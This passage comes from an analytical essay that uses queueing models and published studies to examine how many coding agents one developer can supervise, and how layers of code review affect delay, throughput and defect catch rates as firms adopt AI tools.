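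| Most agents at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Output rose by 63% but the peak number of agents rose by only 41%, so output per agent rose by about 16% (own calculation). This is consistent with the tool reducing unnoticed waiting as well as encouraging people to start more agents. But the planning may explain part of the gain, and the experiment can't separate its effect from the tool's.

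We can't tell from the results how many agents a person can handle, because nobody assigned the developers a number of agents to run. The tasks also limited the number. Two of the six tasks changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so only four could sensibly run at the start. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation, meaning that the work doesn't justify as many robots as the user could control. With the tool, 14 of the 16 developers finished all six tasks.

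No one had to review or merge the code, either. The tool didn't significantly improve the developers' sense of control or their success in redirecting agents, so there is no evidence that it made the agents' work easier to judge. The gain would probably be smaller for a developer whose replies are mostly review.

### What a question costs the other agents

Agents can also save the person's time by asking fewer questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and each lack a piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for that information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep working or searching after it asks, and withdraws the question if it finds the information before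 the person answers. Delays, searches, questions and answers all have costs, and the aim is to minimise the total.

One of the paper's results is that an agent with other work to do should often ask the person sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time waiting, so it may as well search the records first. In one of the paper's examples, the person is available half the time and the records contain the answer half the time. If the agent has one more unit of independent work, its best first move switches from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it works.

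Another result is that no fixed ranking of questions works. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, while task B is less urgent and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for C.

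The best policy takes too long to compute when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by calculating how much each pair of tasks loses by sharing a person. They solve each pair exactly, once with a shared person and once with a person for each task, and take the difference in total penalty. For example, two agents might be stuck until they get an answer, with a penalty per period of delay of 4 for one and 1 for the other. If the person is available half the time, the task with the lower penalty goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2 to the pair's total penalty.

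In 864 small test cases with three or four tasks, this policy came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% to 31% less than three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. Most of that saving came from weighing the costs and benefits of each search and question. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that did this but ignored the price of sharing, and the full policy beat it by only 1.1%. In a separate set of larger tests, the advantage of including the price grew from 2.3% with 4 tasks to 12.1% with 48.

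In the closed loop, the effect of having agents search for answers before asking the person depends on the number of agents. Suppose each agent in Moody's example spends a minute searching before each question and finds the answer a quarter of the time. With 4 agents, the searches reduce output by 5%, because the person would have replied almost at once. With 8, they make almost no difference. With 15, they raise output by 19%, because each answer an agent finds shortens the queue for the others (own calculation, with random stops).

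Wang and colleagues also had real AI agents carry out procurement tasks, four at a time. Pricing saved 11% when the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, and between 0% and 2.5% in the other three settings. The 11% is imprecise because there were only ten runs per setting, but the model predicts a similar 9%. In these runs, interrupting the person with a question cost a tenth as much as delaying a task by one period. A higher interruption cost would strengthen the case for letting agents search. But the model also assumes that search results are correct, and real searches can return outdated information, which weakens the case.

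### Two agents or a dozen

Developers report very different limits. The programmer Simon Willison can start four agents on four problems and is "wiped out for the day" by 11am. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) puts his own limit at three or four. In *How many Claude Codes do you run in parallel?*, Cheng reports that Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, runs 10 to 15 sessions at once. Someone who replied to Cheng had tried four or five and concluded that he was the bottleneck.

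For a two-hour session with three agents, Osmani sizes each task so that he can review the result in half an hour. If the reviews fall within the two hours, a + r is 120 minutes and r is 30, so three agents take up 75% of his time and four take up all of it (own calculation). The closed-loop model thus predicts his ceiling of three to four agents for someone who reviews everything carefully. He also says that the scope of each task matters more than the number of agents, and that a vague brief makes him keep returning to the task, which corresponds to a smaller a in the model.

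Duthu (2026), in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, limited himself to two agents in March 2026 because each needed constant clarifications and approvals. By June he was sometimes running a dozen and found it less tiring than running two. Agents could now take a whole task from a clear goal to finished code, and a new overview showed him which session was waiting. In the model's terms, a had grown, while r and the unnoticed waiting had shrunk.

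Duthu writes that by June he hardly ever had more than two of his ten or more sessions need him within the same five minutes. If "hardly ever" means at most one five-minute stretch in twenty, each of ten sessions needed him no more than about once an hour. At 80% utilisation, that leaves about five minutes for each reply. If every reply were a half-hour review like Osmani's, one person could keep only two agents busy with the same hour-long runs (own calculation, treating stops as random).

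These developers therefore differ in the ratio of an agent's running time to the time a reply takes (a/r). Two agents fully occupy a person if each runs for as long as a reply takes, and twlve do if each runs eleven times that long (own calculation, ignoring randomness). Talent for multitasking may matter too, but better agents and tools more easily explain why Duthu's limit rose sixfold in under three months.

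A developer's limit can also depend on the kind of work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* quotes Willison as saying that he can review and land only one significant change at a time, though he runs lighter tasks alongside it. Osmani similarly sends isolated tasks to background agents, which often need him only at the end, and stays closely involved in tasks that call for judgement. A count of sessions combines both kinds of work. Duthu also counts finished sessions, which take almost none of his time but stay open in case a reviewer has questions.

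### What the usage data show

Most people run far fewer agents than any of these developers. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* examined 30 days of Claude Code usage and found that 84% of users never had more than two sessions active at once. Only 4.7% reached four or more. Several agents were running in 6.1% of active minutes.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same for OpenAI's Codex in the week before 11 June 2026. In organisations outside OpenAI, 67% of users never had two agents working at the same time, compared with 11% of OpenAI's staff. Among the staff, 29% had five or more working at once at some point that week. OpenAI's staff know the models well, face no usage limits and share ready-made instructions for recurring tasks, so model quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

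These are peaks, and averages are much lower. The median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours, an average of 0.3 agents over an eight-hour day. The top 1% ran theirs for about 71 hours a day or more, or roughly three or more agents around the clock (own calculation), so those agents can't have needed much attention at night.

Tessl's *Why Developers Hit a Wall at 4 AI Agents* (2026) summarizes an interview with Nicholas Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of research, and describes four agents as a hard limit on human attention, even for experienced engineers. The usage figures don't establish a limit, because they only show how many agents people ran. A person may run two because she has only two independent tasks or has never tried three. If there were a limit, the same person's output would stop rising as she took on more agents for similar work,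 and neither dataset tests this.

Jellyfish Research reports that users who had reached four or more agents at once were more productive per hour. Their agents also ran on their own far more, with a median autonomy score of 47.5%, against zero for people who used one agent at a time. The model would predict this difference in *a*. But these users were active for a median of 32.5 hours in the month, against 0.7 hours for the single-agent group, so the comparison is largely between regular users and people who had barely tried the product.

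The best number of agents for one developer takes into account only her own time. Duthu closed about thirty small tasks in three weeks with agents, and writes that he reduced the effort behind his own output partly by increasing the effort his teammates spent on review. That is about two extra changes per working day. The five developers described earlier receive 9 changes a day and can review 10, so one colleague with Duthu's habits would make their queue grow without limit (own calculation, assuming one change per task).

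## What each added layer of review costs and catches

Many companies require more than one approval for a change. After a colleague has read the code, a senior engineer, a security team or an architecture board may also have to approve it. Each adds a layer of review with its own queue.

Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, blogs as apenwarr. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026), he repeats a rule someone showed him decades ago, that every layer of approval makes a process ten times slower.

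### The tenfold rule

The rule concerns elapsed time, and Pennarun says that almost all of the extra time is waiting. He gives these examples:

| Step | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| Write a simple bug fix | 30 minutes |
| Have a colleague review it | 5 hours |
| Have the architects approve a design document first | 50 hours, about a week |
| Get all of that onto another team's calendar | 500 hours, about a quarter of a year |

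The next step would be two and a half years, which he says is about how long it takes him to change his company's product direction. He admits he has never heard a theoretical basis for the rule.

In the simplest queueing model, turnaround is the review time divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of the reviewer's time that is booked. A 30-minute review by someone who is 90% booked therefore has a turnaround of 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5 hours. The turnaround would be 2.5 hours at 80% and 10 hours at 95% (own calculation, for someone who reviews all day).

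This match only weakly supports the rule, because other assumptions also give 5 hours. A colleague who sets aside one hour a day for reviewing would take 5 hours on average if reviews filled only 20% of that hour (own calculation, treating the hour as spread evenly over an eight-hour day). The change would then wait mainly because the colleague is doing other work.

A second identical layer adds another 5 hours, for a total of 10. In 1956 Paul Burke proved that if changes arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed, changes also leave the queue at random. The second queue therefore behaves like the first, and the total delay is the sum of the two. Three such layers take 15 hours, whereas the tenfold rule predicts 500.

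The later steps therefore need scarcer approvers, longer reviews, repeated returns or a fixed calendar (own calculation).

| Kind of approval | Average time |
|---|---|
| 30-minute review, approver 90% booked | 5 hours |
| 30-minute review, approver 99% booked | 50 hours |
| 5-hour review, approver 90% booked | 50 hours |
| 30-minute review, approver 90% booked, nine visits in ten end in a return | 50 hours |
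| Short decision by a board that meets every two and a half weeks | 50 hours |
| Request to a team that plans once a quarter and delivers at a random point in the next one | 520 hours |

Each step in Pennarun's examples has a different kind of approver. Architects are scarcer than colleagues, a design takes longer to judge than a bug fix, and another team has its own plans. His rule therefore describes sending work up through an organisation better than it describes adding a second reviewer of the same kind.

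He also thinks coding agents barely change these times. If an agent writes the bug fix in 3 minutes instead of 30, the developer can spend the 27 minutes saved checking it, or pass it on unread to a reviewer who still takes 5 hours. Baolin and Harvey likewise found in *Balancing AI tensions* that engineers often spend the time they save writing code checking it instead. Pennarun also describes a week-long project that an agent helps finish in two hours. The reviewer can't read it all at once, so the developer has to split it up. Reviewing eight pieces one after another, at 5 hours each, would take 40 hours, which is again a working week (own calculation).

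### Separate reviewers or the same ones

An added review layer doesn't reduce throughput if it has enough capacity of its own. If 9 changes a day pass through two layers that can each review 10, the team still ships 9 a day. But each change spends twice as long in review as it would with one layer, so twice as many are open at any time.

But if the same people staff both layers, they can ship only half as many changes. The five developers described earlier can do 10 half-hour reviews a day. If every change needs two reviews, the team can complete only 5 of the 9 changes that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 4 a day. To return to 90% utilisation, each developer would have to review for two hours a day instead of one (own calculation).

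Two reviewers can also read a change at the same time. If each is busy 90% of the time and takes 5 hours on average, the change passes both reviews in about 7 hours, instead of 10 if the second reviewer waits for the first (own calculation, using a standard result for two parallel queues). The reviewing takes the same effort, and both reviewers may report the same error. The second reviewer also sees the code before the author has fixed what the first one found.

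### Changes that go back to the start

If each of two layers sends 30% of changes back to the start, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% get through on any one attempt. The author therefore writes about two versions of each change on average, including the first, or about three versions with three layers. The effect of returns multiplies with each layer, as in Pennarun's rule, but each layer would have to reject 90% of the changes it receives to produce a factor of ten.

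An agent can easily revise a change, but people still have to review it again. The table (own calculation) assumes that changes arrive at random, that the two layers have separate reviewers who can each handle 10 changes a day, and that repeat reviews take as long as first ones.

| Where a rejected change goes | Reviews per approved change | Limit on new changes per day | Time in review at 4 new changes a day |
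|---|---|---|---|
| No rejections | 2 | 10 | 0.3 days |
| Back to the layer that rejected it | 2.9 | 7 | 0.7 days |
| Back to the first layer | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 days |

In this example, time in review halves if the senior approver checks the fixes she requested instead of sending them through the first layer again. The first reviewer then doesn't see the final version, which is a risk if the fix is large.

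In a reply to Pennarun, the programmer Mike McQuaid (2026) recommends avoiding many repeat reviews by approving a change with comments and trusting the author to address them before merging. Suppose one layer can review 10 changes a day, receives 7 new ones and returns 30% of what it reads. Repeat reviews bring the load to 10 a day, so the queue grows without limit. If the reviewers approve with comments instead, the load stays at 7 and turnaround is a third of a day (own calculation). Nobody checks the fixes, though, so this works best for minor comments.

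### What a second check catches

Pennarun also gives the usual argument for a second check. If each check catches 90% of defects, 10 in 100 get past the first and 1 gets past both, so the two together cut defects a hundredfold. That requires the second check to catch 90% of what the first missed. If it catches only half, 5 get through, a twentyfold reduction.

A second reviewer can catch a smaller share of the remaining defects than the first caught of the original ones, even if both are equally skilled and careful. Suppose 80% of defects are easy and every reviewer finds them, while the other 20% are hard and each reviewer has an even chance of finding each one. The first reviewer catches 90% of all defects, leaving only hard ones, and the second catches half of those (own calculation). If the remaining defects require knowledge that neither reviewer has, the second will catch none. For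 example, another general reviewer might well have missed the authenticity defects that got past Chromium OS reviewers, whereas a security specialist would have had a better chance of catching them.

Reviewers may also rely on each other. Pennarun, drawing on the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, describes a factory with two teams of inspectors. The first takes less care because it expects the second to catch what it misses. The second has little reason to look hard, because each defect it finds makes the first team look bad. The workers who make the product also see less reason to be careful.

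Two careless checks can be hardly better than one careful check. If two inspectors each catch 70% of defects, 9% get through both, compared with 10% for a single inspector who catches 90%. If each catches less than 68%, the two together do worse than the single inspector. In the twentyfold example, adding a second check halves the defects that get through, but that gain disappears if authors respond by making twice as many defects (own calculation).

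A second layer also has fewer errors to find, so each error it catches takes more reviewer time. Suppose 50 of 100 changes contain an error and each review takes half an hour.

| Check | Time spent | Errors caught | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 hours | 45 | 1.1 hours |
| Second, catching 90% of the rest | 50 hours | 4.5 | 11 hours |
| Second, catching 50% of the rest | 50 hours | 2.5 | 20 hours |

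If a missed error takes 5 hours to repair, as in the earlier examples, the second check uses more time than it saves (own calculation). It can still be worthwhile for a payment system, where one error might cost far more than 20 hours of work.

A longer first review may be better than a second layer. On the curve that Bartolucci and Vivo use for review time, two half-hour reviews leave the same number of errors as one hour-long review, and the longer review avoids a second wait. An added reviewer is therefore most useful when she knows something the first doesn't, or when the first would be too tired to keep reading.

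An AI reviewer can respond within minutes, so it adds little waiting time, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. If the agent misunderstands a request and writes code and tests to match, a reviewer built on the same model may misread it the same way and find nothing wrong. Running the program, or checking the code against examples from the person who asked for it, gives the reviewer information that the agent didn't use.

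Pennarun mocks developers who expect a reviewing agent to solve the problem. He describes developers whose prototype gets so buggy that every change causes as many bugs as it fixes, so they add an agent to review the code. They then tire of passing messages between the agents, have an agent write a framework to do it, and end up with a new prototype. He offers no measurements, and a reviewing agent can still find errors that the coding agent missed.

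People may also rely too much on an AI check. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors on her own, and an AI system that catches 60% checks the code first. If she stays as careful as before, 4% of errors get past both. If she trusts the AI check and catches only 75% of the remaining errors, 10% get through, the same as without the AI (own calculation).

### An experiment with real inspections

The hundredfold example assumes that a single reviewer finds nearly everything. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested what more reviewers and more sessions add on a commercial project at Lucent Technologies to build a compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned 88 inspections to have one, two or four reviewers per session and one or two sessions. In some of the two-session inspections,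 the code's author had to repair the defects found in the first session before the second began. The researchers drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two did. Splitting four reviewers into two teams of two didn't help either. Repairing the code between sessions made no clear difference to the number of defects found, although few inspections tested this.

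Nearly all the arrangements took a median of about 10 working days from the request to the end of the inspection meeting. The arrangement with two sessions, two reviewers in each, and repairs in between took 20. The simple model of queues in series predicts this doubling, which is far less than a tenfold increase. But the 20-day figure comes from only four inspections, because the researchers dropped the arrangement early. In five inspections with one reviewer per session, repairs between sessions didn't significantly lengthen the process.

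The experiment supports Pennarun's point about waiting. Inspections required a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines, or about 7 person-hours for a typical unit of 300 lines (own calculation). Although several people shared those hours, the inspection took 10 working days.

Reviewers who prepared separately for the same meeting hardly ever found the same defects. Porter and colleagues had planned to use the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many defects the code contained, since a smaller overlap suggests that more remain undetected. They gave up on the method partly because reviewers often had no defects in common. Two reviewers who each caught 90% of defects would share about four-fifths of their combined findings (own calculation), so these reviewers must have caught a much smaller percentage.

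With so little overlap, four reviewers should have found more defects than two reviewers did. They don't seem to have relied on one another, since each found about as many defects while preparing as a member of a two-person team did. But the larger meetings rejected more of the suspected defects, and Porter and colleagues think some of those may have been real. The experiment could also have missed a moderate advantage for larger teams, as it included only 13 four-person inspections and 26 single-session two-person inspections.

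### Approval from outside the team

*Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a report from the software delivery research programme DORA, draws on a survey of almost 1,000 people. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed formal approval from outside the team that wrote them, such as from a change advisory board or a senior manager. Those whose organisations had a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group.

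The first result follows partly from DORA's definitions. DORA groups respondents by how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how often releases fail and how quickly they recover. An approval that delays releases therefore pushes a team towards the low group even if it prevents failures. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because organisations often add approvals after something goes wrong, as DORA points out.

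DORA also found no link between formal approval and lower failure rates. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board was unrelated to availability or failure rates, although effective change management in general was strongly related to availability.

Outside approvers may still catch bad changes despite these results. DORA found that more approvals went with larger and less frequent releases, and a larger release has more chances to fail. Suppose 5% of changes cause a failure and the team releases each one separately, so 5% of releases fail. A new approval board then catches half of the bad changes, but the team responds by releasing ten changes at a time. Now 22% of releases fail, even though the number of failed releases per hundred changes has dropped from 5 to about 2 (own calculation, assuming that changes fail independently). But when a release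 fails, the team now has to find the faulty change among ten, and good changes have to wait for the rest of their batch.

Boards may also reject very little. The anonymous site sysdesign-wiki quotes a UK Financial Conduct Authority review of about a million changes, in which boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw. Some boards rejected none in 2019. A board that rejects nothing has stopped no bad changes, though people may prepare more carefully because they know it will review their work.

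In its guidance on approvals, DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch errors early. Peer review also satisfies rules that forbid authors to approve their own work. DORA recommends extra scrutiny for risky changes, but it warns against responding to failures with more approvals, because the delays lead to larger releases and then to more failures.

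### The reported sign-off rule at Amazon

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had responded to a series of outages on its shopping site by adding a layer of review. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (The Decoder, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one outage lasted six hours. An internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting to discuss the outages, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw two versions of the document.

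Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon specifically denied requiring senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

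Other reports describe temporary controls that apply whether or not engineers used AI. NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, writes that Amazon planned "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* lists two-person reviews among the measures. These reports and Amazon's denial could both be correct, since a rule for critical systems is different from a rule for engineers who use AI. Amazon also says it introduced mandatory peer review for production access after an earlier incident at its cloud division.

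None of these accounts compares outages before and after the new controls, so they can't show whether more approvals helped. But the queueing model can show how much a senior sign-off rule would slow a small team. Suppose two of the five developers are senior, all changes are AI-assisted, each developer submits 1.8 changes a day, and each review takes half an hour. The other three developers can review the seniors' changes, but the seniors must review the 5.4 changes a day that those three submit. With an hour each for reviewing, the seniors can handle only 4. The team's throughput falls from 9 changes a day to 7.6, even though the rule adds no reviews and only restricts who may do them. To get back to 90% utilisation, each senior would have to review for an hour and a half a day (own calculation).

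Sign-off on code might not have prevented the incident Amazon describes, because a senior engineer who consulted the same outdated wiki could have made the same mistake. Amazon says its systems also allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. Limiting the impact of errors would also protect against those that reviewers miss.

### Making reviews unnecessary

Pennarun wants fewer layers of review, but he doesn't think companies can simply delete them. He wants reviewers to prevent whole classes of error so that they never have to make the same comment twice. For example, the formatting tool for the programming language Go made many review comments about spacing unnecessary. When something goes wrong, he thinks a team should treat the coder's mistake as a symptom, ask why the system allowed it, and fix that cause.

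The Lucent experiment suggests that many review comments could be eliminated. Only 18% of the issues recorded at inspection meetings were real defects, while 60% concerned readability or coding style. Porter and colleagues suggested leaving more of the readability and style issues to tools and standards. If such comments took up a fifth of a 30-minute review, automating those checks would shorten it to 24 minutes. For a reviewer at 90% utilisation, this would reduce utilisation to 72% and turnaround from 5 hours to 1.4 (own calculation).

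Pennarun's model for the larger change is Toyota, which by his account eliminated its separate inspection phase and gave every worker a button to stop the production line when they found a defect. American carmakers installed the same buttons, but nobody pressed them for fear of being fired. He concludes that the method depends on trust, and suggests starting with small teams that build well-defined components. Once a component proves reliable, the teams that use it can drop some of their own checks. He expects large companies to find this harder, because deleting their existing review systems would cause chaos.

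He has no data on how often software teams manage this. The evidence against outside approval is stronger than the evidence against review by a colleague, which DORA recommends keeping. In *Quality is relational*, a reply to Pennarun, Ramones agrees that layers cause long delays but thinks review clearly catches bugs and misunderstood requirements. Ramones also thinks its effectiveness varies, and that tired or demoralised reviewers may review superficially.

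Pennarun's remedy also doesn't account for the benefits of review besides finding defects, such as spreading knowledge of the code and keeping it understandable to others. Porter and colleagues mention information sharing and training as possible benefits of inspections but measured only defects, so their third and fourth reviewers may have learned something useful even though they didn't increase the number of defects found. The objection is stronger when an agent writes the code, because a reviewer may be the first person to read it closely.

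Spreading knowledge doesn't always require another approval, though. A colleague can read a change after it has been merged, without delaying anyone, if she makes time for it when nobody is waiting. Checking that code is understandable is harder to postpone, because a confusing change takes more work to rewrite once other code depends on it. That is a reason to have one person read the change before it is merged, but not to have three people approve it in turn.

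## What company data show after firms adopt coding agents

Two large studies from 2026 followed code review as companies adopted AI tools. Two Harvard economists found that review became slower and heavier across hundreds of firms. A study by He and colleagues found that review became thinner at one company. Neither study measured utilisation, so their data can't test the queueing formulas directly, but they do show how far real review teams depart from a queue with fixed capacity.

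### Hundreds of firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover code activity on GitHub, tasks in the issue tracker Jira, calendars, and each firm's use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A team resolves a Jira issue once its code is in use, so resolved issues measure finished work better than pull requests do.

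Because firms adopted the tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes in the same months at firms that hadn't. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, removes any trend that all firms share. It assumes that without the tools, adopters would have developed like the other firms. To support this assumption, Chen and Stratton point out that security checks, legal approval and pilots take far longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth.

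The results differ between versions. A preliminary version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and found no significant rise in features shipped. Jellyfish wrote at the time that its customers' pull requests were moving through the pipeline faster. The August version separates agents from assistants, which suggest code while a developer types. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. The estimated increase from assistants was 5% and not statistically significant.

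The 14 November version adds five months of data. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) lists its main results, and Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) gives the same sample size. The August review figures come from an AI-written summary, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026).

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
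|---|---|---|
| Sample | 718 firms, about 700,000 engineers | 655 firms, 720,542 engineers |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| People or time in review | 14% more workers reviewing | 43.4% more review labour |

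The November estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's upper bound. The effect may really have grown, since agents improved in those five months and firms had more time to learn to use them. But the set of firms also changed, and a borderline estimate could easily change again.

For the August version, Chen and Stratton checked whether larger issues had hidden a rise in output by training a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average prediction did not change. In November they also found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff cautions that bug reports in Jira are not the same as outages, and that companies paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

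### Where the extra changes go

The firms submitted 35.7% more changes but resolved only 13.7% more issues. A longer queue doesn't explain this gap by itself, because once a queue's length stabilizes, changes leave it as fast as they enter. If the missing work were stuck in review, the backlog would grow each month by 22% of the monthly volume before adoption. After a year, a new change would wait more than two months (own calculation). Time to approval rose 56%, which is far too little to match such a wait unless reviews already took months.

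So most of the extra changes must either get through review or be withdrawn. The firms submitted 19% more changes per resolved issue than before (own calculation). Some of the extra changes may repair earlier ones, and some may be improvements that nobody had opened an issue for.

Review also limits output by taking developers away from coding. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% while review labour rose by 43.4%. If labour means time, developers submitted 76% more changes per hour of coding (own calculation) but spent fewer hours coding. The firms kept their queues from growing without limit partly by spending some of the time that agents saved on review.

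People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff concludes that firms can't remove the review bottleneck by hiring, because review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. New staff can learn the code, but that takes time, and the experts probably have to teach them.

GitHub data also show gains shrinking between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. With all three generations of tools, up to autonomous agents, commits (saved sets of edits) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, explains that AI mostly helps early in development, before the tasks that people lead. Part of the drop may come from counting releases, because a team that puts more changes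 into each release will seem to have gained little.

### The model and its projections to 2031

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both how much code developers produce and how good it is when it reaches a reviewer. Reviewing increases when developers submit more changes, and also when the changes are worse, because reviewers send more of them back.

Reviewers in the August data requested revisions on about 25% of changes, up from 13%. If every such request leads to one more review of the same length, the average change needs 1.25 reviews instead of 1.13. Together with 23% more changes, this raises the review load by 36%. For a team that started at 70% utilisation and didn't add capacity, the extra changes alone would make each pass through review take 2.2 times as long. Including the extra revision requests would raise this to 6.3 times as long (own calculation, using the simplest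 queue).

Adding reviewers shortens the queue whether the problem is the volume of code or its quality, because an extra reviewer can handle a returned change as well as a new one. Better drafts would achieve the same with fewer people. Pipeline Mag, by contrast, concludes that firms which add reviewers are treating volume when the real problem is quality.

The rise in requested revisions doesn't prove that drafts got worse, either. A junior engineer interviewed for the paper said that after AI-generated commits caused outages, a new rule required a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. Reviewers under such a rule may ask for changes they used to let pass. The same engineer relied on a single senior approver, who could review the work about once a week. A change submitted at a random moment would then wait three and a half days on average, even if the approver had time to review everything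 in each session (own calculation).

Chen and Stratton also use the model to project software output over the next five years. If review keeps its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These increases work out to about 10% and 35% a year, respectively (own calculation).

Amdahl's law helps explain why output would level off. If 63% of the work behind each finished feature never got faster, even instant coding could raise output by only 58% (own calculation). Chen and Stratton's model is more detailed because it allows firms to move people between coding and review. But people would still have to spend time reviewing each piece of work, and a firm has a limited number of people.

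These scenarios assume a pace of review rather than predict one. Woodruff expects company boards to see the gap between the two figures and demand faster review. He fears managers will settle for reviews that only look faster, because time to approval falls just as much when people approve code they haven't understood.

### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues had the full records of one business-software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, so they could look more closely at who reviewed what. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025, before the June mandate to double merged changes, and 44.3 in April 2026.

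He and colleagues attribute a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, based on a comparison with coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. The rest occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have caused that too, but their method can't separate its effect from the effects of other events at the time.

At the company described earlier, each reviewer's load doubled, human review fell from 89% of changes to 68%, and automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. By the end, at least half of all changes must have had both kinds of review (own calculation), so the company did not simply split its changes between people and software.

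Quality held up on the few measures available, including the share of reversals mentioned earlier. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. He and colleagues had no records of incidents, and their figures would not show slow damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain.

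To study delays, the researchers compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. After the mandate, AI-labelled changes waited about 15% longer for a first human review. They then took 20% longer to merge or close, and 22% longer overall. They received 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

He and colleagues see this as the bottleneck expected when code is written faster but human review capacity doesn't increase. But the comparison is poorly suited to detecting congestion. If labelled and unlabelled changes wait for the same reviewers in the same month, a long queue delays both, and the comparison cancels out that shared delay. The remaining difference comes from how people handle AI-written code, which they may find harder to follow or trust less.

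Their figures for the slowest changes are better evidence of a queue. During 2025, the threshold for the slowest tenth of all merged changes rose to about 66 hours from first commit to merge. It fell in early 2026 as more changes skipped human review, but changes that still received written comments stayed slow.

### Why one study finds heavier review and the other thinner

The simplest explanation is that reviewers' workloads grew by very different amounts. In Chen and Stratton's August figures, 14% more workers reviewed 23% more changes, or about 8% more changes each (own calculation, assuming the total number of workers stayed the same). At He and colleagues' company, changes per reviewer doubled. Reviewers can handle 8% more changes by spending a little less time on their own code. With twice as many, they have to skip some or skim them, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model of skipped review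 also predicts.

Company policy widened the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied had no limits on AI spending and a public target for merged changes. It put automated reviewers on most changes and eventually let software approve some of them. About four in five firms in the Jellyfish study had used AI review tools, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag. At least one firm in the study had made its approval rules stricter.

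Local conditions also matter in public code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve lies between repositories. This between-repository variation was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's in the same repositories. The result doesn't show which rules or habits cause these differences, but a single average effect of agents on review would hide much of the variation.

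The studies also measure different things, which makes their results look further apart than they are. Woodruff predicted that most teams would turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew this after reading the November version, in which comments per change went up. However, the average can rise even as more changes go unread. At He and colleagues' company, the average number of human comments on a developer's changes rose by about 40% after the mandate, not counting any effect of the developer's own AI use. Over much the same period, the share of changes with any written comment from a human reviewer nearly halved. Reviewers apparently wrote more about fewer changes, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the average gives each developer equal weight and the share gives more weight to those who submit a lot.

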